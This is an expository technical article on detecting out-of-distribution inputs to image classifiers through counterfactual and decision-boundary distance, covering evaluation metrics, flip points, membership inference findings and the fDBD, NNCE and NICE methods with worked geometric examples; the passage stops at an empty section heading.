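# Counterfactual distance as a signal that an input is out of distribution

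## Unfamiliar inputs, decision boundaries and counterfactual explanations

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a trained classifier that do not come from the distribution behind its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) trained a three-layer network on only the handwritten digits 0 to 5. It classified 98% of new digits from these six classes correctly, but it also classified an 8 as a 3. Some detectors try to identify such inputs by measuring how much an input would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

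The network could not have classified the image correctly, because none of its six outputs stands for "something else". Its earlier layers turn the image into a vector $z$, the embedding. A final linear layer then computes one number for each class, the logit $\ell_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$ are learned in training. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, so it assigns every image to one of the six classes.

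The network's confidence doesn't help much either. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{\ell_c} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, which add up to one over the known classes. Suppose the 8 produces a logit of 4 for "3", 1 for "2" and 0 for the other four digits. Softmax then gives "3" a probability of 89%. Lowering all six logits by 3 leaves the probability at 89%, because only the differences between logits count. The probability can therefore be high even if the image resembles none of the six digits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier, and the winning digit received an average probability of 91%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to the training task. A network trained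 only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has the features that separate the two.

An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier without changing its predictions. It computes a score $S(x)$ for the input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $S(x) \geq \tau$, it accepts the input as in-distribution (ID). Otherwise it flags the input, so that the system can raise a warning or hand the case to a person. Some papers use the opposite sign, so that low scores mean ID. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) explains that the threshold is usually set so that the detector accepts a high share of ID data, typically 95%. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance.

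### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An input can differ from the training data in its class or in its appearance. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, uses the standard terms "semantic shift" for new classes and "covariate shift" for known classes that appear under different lighting or in a different style or quality. Both are changes of distribution, but in most work on OOD detection only new classes count as OOD. A dim photograph of a known object counts as ID because a decent classifier should still recognise it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, includes a harder test in which the detector must accept such altered images of known classes while still rejecting new classes.

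The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs builds on this. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also look clearly different. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are also everyday photographs but of other things. The far-OOD images include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures. An 8 shown to the 0-to-5 network is very near-OOD, because it has the same kind of pen stroke on the same background as the training digits.

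An input can also be unusual without being OOD. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier may simply be a rare draw from the training distribution. A badly written 5, for example, can look like nothing else in the training set and still be ID. A score that measures how unusual an input is will still tend to flag it.

### Measuring a detector

Papers in this literature often report two numbers, and both can be computed from a toy example. The example has 20 ID inputs with scores 11, 12, 13, ..., 30, and five OOD inputs with scores 5, 8, 11.5, 15.5 and 20.5.

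AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The 20 ID inputs and five OOD inputs form 100 pairs. The OOD inputs at 5 and 8 score lower than all 20 ID inputs, the one at 11.5 scores lower than 19, the one at 15.5 lower than 15 and the one at 20.5 lower than 10. In total, 84 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

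FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate"; ID is the positive class, so a false positive is an accepted OOD input. Here, a threshold of 12 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs. Two of the five OOD inputs lie above it, so FPR95 is 40%.

A few unusual ID inputs can greatly worsen FPR95 while barely changing AUROC. If the two lowest ID scores drop from 11 and 12 to 6 and 7, AUROC falls only from 84% to 81%. But the threshold must fall to 7, so four of the five OOD inputs pass and FPR95 doubles to 80%. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared the softmax probability with another function of the same logits, using a CIFAR-10 network and photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. The new score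 improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, although this strongly affects how useful a detector is in practice. At the usual threshold, a detector flags one ID input in twenty. If one input in a thousand is OOD, an operator will see about fifty false alarms for every correct alarm, even if the detector's FPR95 is excellent.

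### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision to the person affected by describing what would have led to a different result. They argued that the European Union's data protection regulation contains no legally binding right to an explanation of such decisions, and that the inner workings of a model with millions of variables are extremely hard to describe to a layperson. In their example, a rejected loan applicant learns that her income was £30,000 and that she would have received the loan with £45,000. This can help her understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change before she applies again, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internal logic.

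Finding such a statement is an optimisation problem. In its plainest form, given an input $x$ and a classifier $f$, the task is to find

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \; \text{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

The result $x'$ is a counterfactual, a version of the input that the model classifies differently but that is as close as possible to the original. One can also require a particular new output $y'$, as Wachter and colleagues did by keeping the trained model fixed and minimising $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + \text{dist}(x, x')$ over $x'$. The first term penalises outputs far from $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the original input. They raised the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the model's output was close enough to $y'$. Because this search can get stuck in a poor solution, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

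The counterfactual a search finds depends heavily on how distance is defined. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, on a scale where 0 is average, from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a predicted result of 0.17. They searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would lower the prediction to 0. With ordinary squared distance, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score only to 38.4. When they scaled each variable by how much it varies in the data, the search cut the grade average only to 3.0 and the exam score to 34. Any method that uses the size of a counterfactual change therefore also depends on the choice of distance measure.

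A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. In embedding space, the boundaries are made of flat pieces. The network switches between "3" and "2" where their logits are equal, $(w_3 - w_2) \cdot z + (b_3 - b_2) = 0$, provided no other class has a higher logit there. In pixel space, the earlier layers can bend the same boundary into almost any shape. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that moves an input, or its embedding, into another class's region.

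A practical search rarely finds the smallest possible change. One simple method uses the nearest unlike neighbour as the counterfactual. This is the closest training example that the model assigns to a different class, and it normally lies some way beyond the boundary. The counterfactual distance, meaning the distance from the input to whatever the search returns, is therefore never smaller than the boundary distance to that class and may be much larger.

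### The same search with a hostile purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Producing one means finding a small change that alters the classification, which is the problem just described. Wachter and colleagues therefore called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that they are formally equivalent and differ in whether the changed numbers mean something to a person, as a salary does but a single pixel doesn't. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues persuasively that they differ by definition, because only an adversarial example has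 to be misclassified. A classifier that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, but an image of a 3 would still have counterfactuals, such as a similar-looking image that really is a 9. He also notes that attackers change meaningful variables too. For example, a loan applicant who gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she owns has found an adversarial example.

His second distinction concerns distance. An attack succeeds even if a smaller change would have worked, but an explanation that changes more than necessary can mislead, because some of the changes may have had no effect on the outcome. If a counterfactual for a loan decision changes both the applicant's income and her gender when changing her income would have been enough, gender will look like a cause of the decision.

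For images, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples mostly coincide in practice. Freiesleben explains that the training images fill a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest point with a different label will therefore probably lie where the network has never had data and its answers are unreliable. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular techniques for the two tasks are equivalent, and upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be otherwise.

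An OOD input complicates Freiesleben's test. The 0-to-5 network already misclassifies the 8, and any label it gives after a small change is also wrong as long as the image still shows an 8. Correctness therefore cannot separate the altered images into explanations and attacks, but their distance from the original is still well defined.

### From explanation to detection

Most established out-of-distribution detectors do not use counterfactual distance. They compute a score from the logits or from where the input's embedding lies among the training embeddings. Six of these detectors are the usual baselines.

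Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, scores an input by the probability of its predicted class. It works to the extent that OOD inputs tend to get somewhat lower values than ID inputs, even when both are high. The energy score of Liu and colleagues, in its simplest form $\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$, depends on the overall height of the logits. In the example of the 8, it would fall from 4.1 to 1.1 if all six logits dropped by 3, while the softmax probability would not change. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax. It also changes each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, because this tends to raise the scores of ID images more.

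The Mahalanobis detector from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance from an input's embedding to the nearest class average, adjusting for how widely the training embeddings spread in each direction. The $k$-nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues rescales embeddings to length one and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training embedding, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses both the embedding and the logits. It takes the part of the embedding outside the main directions of variation in the training data, converts its length into the logit of an imaginary "OOD class", and compares that logit with those of the real classes.

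The embedding-based scores depend on how far an input lies from the training data. The counterfactual proposal instead uses the distance from the input to a nearby point that the model classifies differently, usually after some normalisation, as the OOD score. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, estimate this distance with a formula, while Stoica and colleagues search for actual counterfactuals. Both groups expect a smaller change to alter the network's answer when the input is unfamiliar, so the 8 misread as a "3" should need a smaller change than a genuine 3 before its label switches.

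## Why an unfamiliar input might need a smaller change

Unfamiliar inputs are expected to need smaller changes because of how a classifier learns. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. With two classes this equals $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct logit minus the other one. A training example on the decision boundary has $m = 0$ and a loss of 0.69. At $m = 2$ the network classifies it correctly with a loss of 0.13, but at $m = 4$ the loss is only 0.02. Training therefore keeps increasing $m$ after the classification is correct. Since $m$ equals the embedding's distance from the boundary times the length of $w_1 - w_2$, part of the increase can come from longer weight vectors, but the rest has to come from embeddings moving deeper into their class regions.

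Neural collapse is the state a network reaches after long training. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) describes its four parts. The training embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, the class centre. The centres end up equally far from the training mean and at equal angles to one another, and with $C$ classes the cosine between any two centres, measured from that mean, is $-1/(C-1)$. Each class's weight vector points in the direction from the training mean to its centre. The network in effect assigns every embedding to the class with the nearest centre.

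Three classes in a plane can fit this pattern. If the training mean is at the origin and the three class centres are 3 units from it, 120° apart, the boundaries are three rays that start at the mean and run halfway between neighbouring centres. Each centre is $3 \sin 60° \approx 2.6$ units from the nearest boundary, the greatest distance possible for a point 3 units from the mean.

New ID inputs resemble the training data, so their embeddings should land near the centres too. Training has not moved the embedding of an unfamiliar input towards any centre. Liu and Qin checked this during the training of a CIFAR-10 network, using photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. Measured from the training mean, the embeddings of new CIFAR-10 images were more closely aligned with the weight vector of the predicted class than those of the house numbers were. After 50 passes through the training data,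 a score that combined this alignment with the length of the embedding reached an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for the softmax probability.

An embedding can be far from every centre without being close to a boundary, so the argument also has to show that unfamiliar inputs tend to land near one. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) gives some support for this. As inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs often converge to a constant, which tends to be close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that guess gives every class the same probability. All logits are then equal, which puts the embedding where the boundaries meet. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) offer a compatible explanation, which is that detectors built on deep networks respond to the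 absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An input with few familiar features gives no class a much higher logit than the others.

Tight clusters of training embeddings do not guarantee any of this. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a finding by Haas and colleagues that embeddings close to neural collapse can make OOD inputs harder to separate. A plausible reason is that a network that discards everything irrelevant to its own classes also discards much of what makes a new input different. The training procedure in *BootOOD* (2025) encourages separation directly by creating stand-ins for OOD embeddings and pushing them towards shorter lengths and away from the directions of the known classes.

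### Crossing a boundary or becoming a normal example

One could just as easily expect an unfamiliar input to need a larger change. Turning a photograph of an aeroplane into a convincing handwritten 3 would mean repainting nearly every pixel, whereas turning a 5 into a 3 takes only a stroke or two.

The two expectations concern different changes. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that gives the input a different label. At the boundary, two logits are equal, and the picture can still show an aeroplane. In the aeroplane example, the altered input must also look like a normal member of its new class. This extra requirement can't make the smallest sufficient change any smaller, and for a strange input it may make it much larger.

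In the three-class plane, suppose the training embeddings of each class fill a disc of radius 2 around its centre. An embedding right beside a boundary and 12 units from the mean changes class after a tiny move, but it is 8.8 units from the nearest disc. An embedding at a class centre is 2.6 units from the boundary and 3.2 units from the nearest disc of another class. The outlying embedding therefore needs a smaller change than the central one to get a new label, but a larger change to become typical of the new class. The two expectations don't always conflict. An embedding at the training mean is on the boundaries and 1 unit from every disc, so both changes are smaller than for the class centre.

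Whether an OOD input should need a smaller change depends partly on the search used to find the counterfactual. Stoica and colleagues illustrate their detector with a drawing of an OOD input that lies between three classes and close to their boundaries, and they take their theory from Liu and Qin's work on boundary distance. But the searches they tested are based on nearest neighbours, so the distance can also include the stretch beyond the boundary, which gives some reason to expect an OOD input to need a larger change.

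### Flip points and classification errors

Five years before Liu and Qin's detector, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, measured the distance from an input to the decision boundary to judge how far to trust a prediction. A flip point is an input at which two classes tie for the highest output. If a network assigns $x$ to class $i$, the closest flip point between classes $i$ and $j$ is the $\hat{x}$ that minimises $\|\hat{x} - x\|$ subject to $p_i(\hat{x}) = p_j(\hat{x})$, where $p_k$ is the output for class $k$ and every other class has a lower output. With ten classes, each input has nine such points.

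Like the search of Wachter and colleagues, this one can get stuck. In a follow-up, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) ran several solvers from the original image. The solvers nearly always reached the same point, and one found a closer point for fewer than 5% of images. Because the boundaries are curved, treating the network's outputs as linear gives inaccurate distances. For a network that separated ships from aeroplanes, this estimate put the boundary too close by a factor of about two for the images nearest the boundary and 20 or more for some others.

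In their main experiment, they trained two 12-layer networks on handwritten digits, each on half of the training images. Each network misclassified about 2.4% of the half it had not seen. These errors almost always lay close to a flip point, while correctly classified images tended to lie much farther away. Softmax probability did not separate the errors this way, since more than 73% of them had a probability of at least 80%. One network classified an 8 as a 3 with 98% probability. That image was 0.16 from a tie between 3 and 8, 0.56 from the next closest tie, between 3 and 5, and 2.16 from a tie between 3 and 4.

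A second dataset labeled breast tissue samples as malignant or benign. In the test set, the average distance to the closest flip point was 0.022 for wrong predictions and 0.103 for right ones, although every wrong prediction had a softmax probability of at least 97.4%. The gap is large, but the test set had only about 114 cases, and the network got about six wrong.

These results concern errors, not unfamiliar inputs. Every misread digit belonged to a class the network knew, and the correct class often lay just across the boundary. For the 8 above, the nearest boundary was with the correct class. An OOD input has no correct class on the other side, so this explanation for a short distance doesn't apply to it.

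Yousefzadeh and O'Leary expected the reverse for OOD data. They suggested that OOD points in a training set would appear as misclassified points far from their closest flip points, and that finding them could expose faulty data or poorly represented groups, such as faces of people from a certain race. They did not test this. Distinguishing between a new label and a plausible example does not resolve the disagreement, because both views concern distance to the boundary. The answer depends on whether the network places an unusual example between classes or deep inside the wrong one.

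### Distance and membership in the training set

Privacy research offers a more direct test of whether training moves boundaries away from the data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues estimated how far each example was from the decision boundary and guessed that it was in the training set if the distance was large. This worked about as well as attacks that use the model's confidence, but became steadily less successful as the training set grew.

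*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) reports that changing one CIFAR-10 network's label required altering training images by an average of 1.08, but new images from the same dataset by only 0.11. The network had overfitted so badly that an attacker who guessed "member" for every correctly classified image would have reached an AUROC of 81.5%. The gap between training and new images was smaller in networks trained on more data.

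Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) applied the idea to counterfactual explanations in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*. In their set-up, a model owner trains a classifier and tosses a coin to decide whether to pick someone with an unfavourable prediction from the training set or from the wider population. The attacker sees the person's data and one counterfactual, and guesses that the person was in the training set if the distance between the two is above a threshold. The experiments covered census incomes, home equity credit and hospital readmissions, with 5,000 training records each.

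The effect was mostly tiny. With a gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues, the attack's AUROC was 49.7% on the income data, 50.5% on the hospital data and 58.9% on the credit data. A random search for counterfactuals gave 50.4%, 50.0% and 54.1%. Pawelczyk and colleagues still regard the leak as serious, because an attack that exposes a few people with high confidence does harm even if it fails on average. But these averages are weak evidence that familiar points generally lie farther from boundaries. The effect was clearer on synthetic data with many features. In linear models with 5,000 training examples, the gap between the distances of training and new examples grew as the number of features rose from 100 into the thousands.

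Their best result on real data ran in the opposite direction. It came from a search that used a generative model, which learns to produce realistic records, so that each counterfactual would resemble the data. A refined attack compared each distance with those from models trained on other samples. It reached 67.9% on the credit data, but only by guessing "member" when the distance was unusually small. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that generative models tend to produce records close to their training examples, and that this outweighed the effect of the boundary. When a search requires plausible counterfactuals, a short distance can therefore indicate a training example rather than an unfamiliar input.

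A large membership effect would make OOD detection harder. The ID inputs that a detector receives after deployment are new, so they are non-members. If only the training examples are far from the boundaries, new ID inputs will look unfamiliar too. Detection therefore requires new ID inputs to have distances similar to those of the training data, and OOD inputs to have different ones. In the breast tissue data, correctly classified cases met the first condition, with almost the same average distance in the training set (0.106) as in the test set (0.103).

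### Liu and Qin's observation and model

Liu and Qin compared ID and OOD inputs directly. Using a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, they estimated how far each image's embedding lay from the boundaries of the nine classes the network had not predicted, then averaged those distances. New CIFAR-10 images tended to lie farther from the boundaries than photographs of house numbers, although the two groups overlapped. They saw the same tendency in a second CIFAR-10 network and in one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. House numbers look quite unlike CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so that comparison is fairly easy.

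They then grouped the images by the distance of their embeddings from the training mean. In both datasets, boundary distance rose with distance from the mean. A house number far from the mean could therefore have the same boundary distance as a CIFAR-10 image closer to it, even though boundary distance separated the two kinds of image well within each group.

To explain both patterns, Liu and Qin model the ID embeddings as $C$ equally common Gaussian clusters, one for each class. Cluster $i$ has centre $\mu_i$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The centres have the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse, and the mean of all ID embeddings is at the origin. An embedding $z$ belongs to the class whose centre has the largest inner product with it. For a $z$ in class $i$, the distance to the boundary with class $j$ is

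$$d(z, S_{ij}) = \frac{\langle z, \mu_i - \mu_j \rangle}{\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|},$$

and $d(z, S)$ is the distance to the nearest boundary. The ID region $I$ consists of all points within $2\sigma$ of some centre. The model assumes that the ball around each centre lies wholly inside its own class region and that OOD embeddings lie outside all the balls.

Let $E_r$ be the set of points at distance $r$ from the mean. Proposition 5.1 states that the average boundary distance grows with $r$. For any $r_0 < r_1$,

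$$\text{avg}_{z \in E_{r_0}} \, d(z, S) \; < \; \text{avg}_{z \in E_{r_1}} \, d(z, S).$$

All boundaries in the model pass through the mean, so doubling $z$ leaves its class unchanged and doubles its boundary distance.

This makes raw distance misleading. In the three-class plane, an embedding 3 units from the mean and 45° away from the nearest centre's direction has a boundary distance of $3 \sin 15° \approx 0.8$, well below the 2.6 of a class centre. At 12 units in the same direction, its boundary distance is 3.1, so a raw score would rank it as more typical than the centre. Both detectors divide by the distance from the mean, which gives 0.26 for the embedding at either position and 0.87 for the centre.

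Liu and Qin tested the correction on an ImageNet network with four sets of OOD photographs. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the average boundary distance, that distance divided by the distance from the training mean, and the distance from the mean alone.

| OOD images | Raw distance | Divided distance | Distance from mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 86.8 | 92.1 | 41.9 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 90.5 | 93.7 | 47.8 |
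| SUN (scenes) | 85.6 | 87.0 | 58.6 |
| Places (scenes) | 83.1 | 84.3 | 59.0 |

A value below 50% in the last column means the OOD embeddings tend to lie farther from the mean than the ID embeddings. The correction helps most for textures, where this tendency is strongest, and least for the two sets of scenes, which tend to lie closer to the mean. This pattern is what one would expect if raw distance is inflated for inputs far from the mean.

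Proposition 5.2 compares ID and OOD embeddings at the same distance from the mean. For $\sigma < r < 5\sigma$,

$$\text{avg}_{z \in I \cap E_r} \, d(z, S) \; > \; \text{avg}_{z \in E_r \setminus I} \, d(z, S).$$

The proof follows a path along the sphere $E_r$ from the direction of a class centre to a boundary and shows that the boundary distance decreases along the whole path. In the plane, with $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 3$, the points within about 39° of a centre's direction count as ID and have an average boundary distance of 1.9. The remaining points average 0.5.

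The symmetrical arrangement makes the boundaries pass through the mean, which gives Proposition 5.1 its exact proportionality. It also makes boundary distance nearly interchangeable with a simpler measure, the cosine of the angle between the embedding and its class centre. In this model, the average distance to all the other classes, divided by $r$, is a constant times that cosine. A real network has uneven classes and offsets $b_c$, so these relations hold only approximately.

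Proposition 5.2 depends mainly on the assumption that OOD embeddings stay away from the class centres. Given that assumption, the proof is short, because at a fixed distance from the mean, moving away from a centre means moving towards a boundary. Whether a trained network satisfies the assumption has to be tested empirically, and some networks map particular OOD inputs deep into a class region.

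The proposition also averages over every direction outside the ID region, as if OOD embeddings were spread evenly, but real OOD images of one kind may all have embeddings in the same place. An embedding 12 units from the mean, directly beyond a class centre, is far outside the ID region of the plane. Yet its boundary distance is 10.4, and dividing that by its distance from the mean gives 0.87, the same value as for the class centre.

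The two-standard-deviation rule also breaks down in high dimensions. A ball of radius $2\sigma$ contains 86% of a Gaussian cluster in two dimensions, 5% in ten, and practically nothing in the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18 embedding. Taken literally, the model therefore puts nearly all ID embeddings outside the region that is supposed to represent them. A larger ball would solve this, but the argument then needs clusters that are tight enough, relative to the distance between their centres, for the larger balls to fit inside their class regions.

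## Computing the distance and turning it into a score

Liu and Qin's model idealises the embeddings, but a detector has to use the weights and offsets of a trained network. Computing the boundary distance is manageable in embedding space, because only the final linear layer is needed to get from an embedding to its label. A short formula gives a lower bound on the distance, and solving a small optimisation problem gives the exact value. Every counterfactual that a search finds gives an upper bound.

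A network with three classes and two-dimensional embeddings is enough to compare these methods. Its weight vectors are $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $w_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, all offsets are zero, and the training mean is at the origin. The boundaries form the same pattern as in the earlier three-class plane. The network assigns all of the following embeddings to class 1:

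- $A = (4, 0)$ lies exactly in the direction of $w_1$.
- $B = (2, 3)$ lies close to the boundary with class 2.
- $C = (40, 0)$ lies in the same direction as $A$ but ten times as far out.

### A formula for the distance

The logits of $B$ are 2 for class 1, 1.598 for class 2 and −3.598 for class 3. Changing the label of $B$ to 2 requires closing the gap of 0.402 between the first two logits. The gap shrinks fastest if the embedding moves in the direction of $w_2 - w_1$, where each unit of movement reduces it by $\|w_1 - w_2\| = 1.732$. The distance is therefore $0.402 / 1.732 = 0.232$.

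Liu and Qin use this calculation for every class in their detector, fDBD. For an embedding $z$ with predicted class $f$ and another class $c$, their estimate is

$$\tilde D(z, c) = \frac{|(w_f - w_c) \cdot z + b_f - b_c|}{\|w_f - w_c\|}.$$

This is the ordinary distance from a point to a plane, here the plane on which classes $f$ and $c$ have equal logits.

The estimate is a lower bound on the distance from $z$ to the region $R_c$, where class $c$ has the highest logit of all classes. The formula gives the distance to the half-space $H_c$, where the logit of $c$ is at least as high as that of $f$. Since $H_c$ contains $R_c$, the nearest point of $H_c$ is at least as close to $z$ as the nearest point of $R_c$.

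The formula is exact for the class $c$ with the smallest estimate, though it can be wrong for other classes. Let $p$ be the point closest to $z$ on the nearest of these planes. Every other class's plane is at least as far from $z$, so moving the embedding straight from $z$ to $p$ doesn't cross any of them. At $p$, then, $c$ ties with $f$ and no class has a higher logit. This puts $p$ on the edge of $R_c$, at a distance of exactly $\tilde D(z, c)$ from $z$. The formula therefore gives the size of the smallest change to the embedding that alters the label.

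The formula makes such an error for $B$ and class 3. It gives a distance of $(2 + 3.598)/1.732 = 3.232$, and the nearest point on the plane between classes 1 and 3 is $(-0.80, 1.38)$. Both classes have a logit of −0.80 there, but class 2 has a logit of 1.60. The classifier therefore predicts class 2 at that point, and reaching class 3 takes a larger change.

### The exact distance

The exact distance comes from minimising $\|z' - z\|^2$ over $z'$ while requiring that $c$'s logit is at least as high as every other class's. With $C$ classes and a linear final layer, this gives $C - 1$ linear constraints, each of which confines $z'$ to a half-space. The region for $c$ is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Liu and Qin are therefore wrong to justify their estimate by calling the region non-convex.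 The union of all the *other* classes' regions is generally non-convex, and a single class's region in pixel space can be too.

Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program. This one has a single best solution, which standard solvers can find, whereas a search in pixel space can get stuck in a local minimum. For $B$ and class 3, the solution is the origin, where the three regions meet, at a distance of $\sqrt{13} = 3.606$. The formula gives 3.232, which is about 10% too low.

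On a real network, the error appears to be much smaller. Liu and Qin compared their formula with an adversarial attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches step by step for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. They ran the attack on the embeddings of a CIFAR-10 network, with up to 500 steps per search, and it reached the chosen class nearly every time. The true distance to the boundary lies between the formula's result, which can't be too high, and the attack's, which can't be too low. The two results differed by less than 1.5%, so the formula was within 1.5% of the true distance.

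Errors may be larger than that figure for some kinds of embedding. For $A$, which points directly at its class, the formula is exact for both other classes. It fails for $B$ because class 2 lies between $B$ and class 3. Errors should therefore concentrate among embeddings near a boundary, which the detector is supposed to flag.

### Searching for a counterfactual

The search method affects how far the counterfactual distance exceeds the boundary distance. Gradient searches like the one by Wachter and colleagues change the input in small steps that favour the target class. *BOOD* (2025), a method for generating artificial OOD embeddings, uses a search of this kind to find training embeddings near a boundary. It alters each embedding in steps until the label changes or the search reaches a maximum number of steps. It uses the number of steps as a proxy for distance and keeps the embeddings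 with the lowest counts. The step count is enough to pick out the most sensitive examples, but it is coarse because all embeddings that change label on the same step get the same value.

Integer programming can find the closest counterfactual even in pixel space. Many networks consist of units that either are switched off or pass on their input unchanged, and the program represents each unit's state with a yes-or-no variable. Stoica and colleagues point out that such problems are NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Integer programming is unnecessary in embedding space, because the quadratic program already gives the exact answer there.

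Stoica and colleagues chose two searches that rely on training examples instead. The simpler one, NNCE (nearest-neighbour counterfactual explainer), returns the nearest unlike neighbour. To score an embedding, the detector needs one such neighbour for each class, which is the closest training embedding that the network assigns to that class. Finding it only requires computing distances and keeping the smallest.

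The NNCE distance depends on the training set as well as on the boundaries. Suppose that classes 2 and 3 of the three-class network have one training example each, at $(-2, 3.464)$ and $(-2, -3.464)$. The distance from $B$ to the class 2 example is 4.027, although the boundary is only 0.232 away. For class 3, the distances are 7.602 to the example and 3.606 to the boundary. A larger training set would reduce the excess over the boundary distance, since additional examples can only bring the nearest one closer. A stray example near a boundary can also shorten the distance for many inputs.

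### Copying features from the neighbour

The other search is NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations), which starts from a nearest unlike neighbour and tries to get closer to the input. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) designed it for tables that mix numbers and categories, such as loan applications or customs declarations. They wanted it to explain every decision from any type of classifier, quickly enough for customs officers who check many cases a minute.

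The search first finds the closest training example that the model classifies correctly and whose predicted class differs from the input's. For this step, the distance between two records is the sum of the differences in each feature. A numerical difference counts as a fraction of that feature's range in the training data, and two different categories count as 1. The search then proceeds in rounds, each time creating one candidate for every feature in which the current record still differs from this neighbour, by copying the neighbour's value. It keeps the candidate with the highest reward and stops if that candidate's predicted class differs from the input's. Otherwise, it starts another round from that candidate. The search always succeeds, because copying every feature produces the neighbour itself, which has a different predicted class.

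Brughmans and colleagues offer three rewards. The first favours the candidate that moves the model's output furthest towards the other class, which tends to keep the number of changed features small. The second divides this movement by the distance the candidate adds. The third multiplies the movement by the reduction in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce the training data, and it tends to reproduce implausible records badly. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on an R package that includes NICE, the search checks whether the label has changed only for the candidate with the highest reward. With the distance-based reward, it can therefore miss a candidate that has already changed class.

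In the OOD detector, the features are the coordinates of the embedding. Starting from $B$ with the class 2 example as the neighbour, NICE copies the first coordinate and gets $(-2, 3)$, which belongs to class 2. The distance is 4, only slightly less than the neighbour's 4.027, because NICE can't move a coordinate only part of the way to the neighbour's value. With hundreds of coordinates, the reduction can be much larger. Stoica and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 test images had an average score of 0.32 with NNCE and 0.14 with NICE.

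Brughmans and colleagues wrote NICE for two classes, where a new label can only be the other one. With more than two classes, the search can reach the wrong class first. On the way from $B$ to the class 3 example, copying the first coordinate again produces $(-2, 3)$, which belongs to class 2. If the search stopped at any new label, it would stop there, and the detector would record a distance to class 2 instead of class 3.

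### Accuracy and cost

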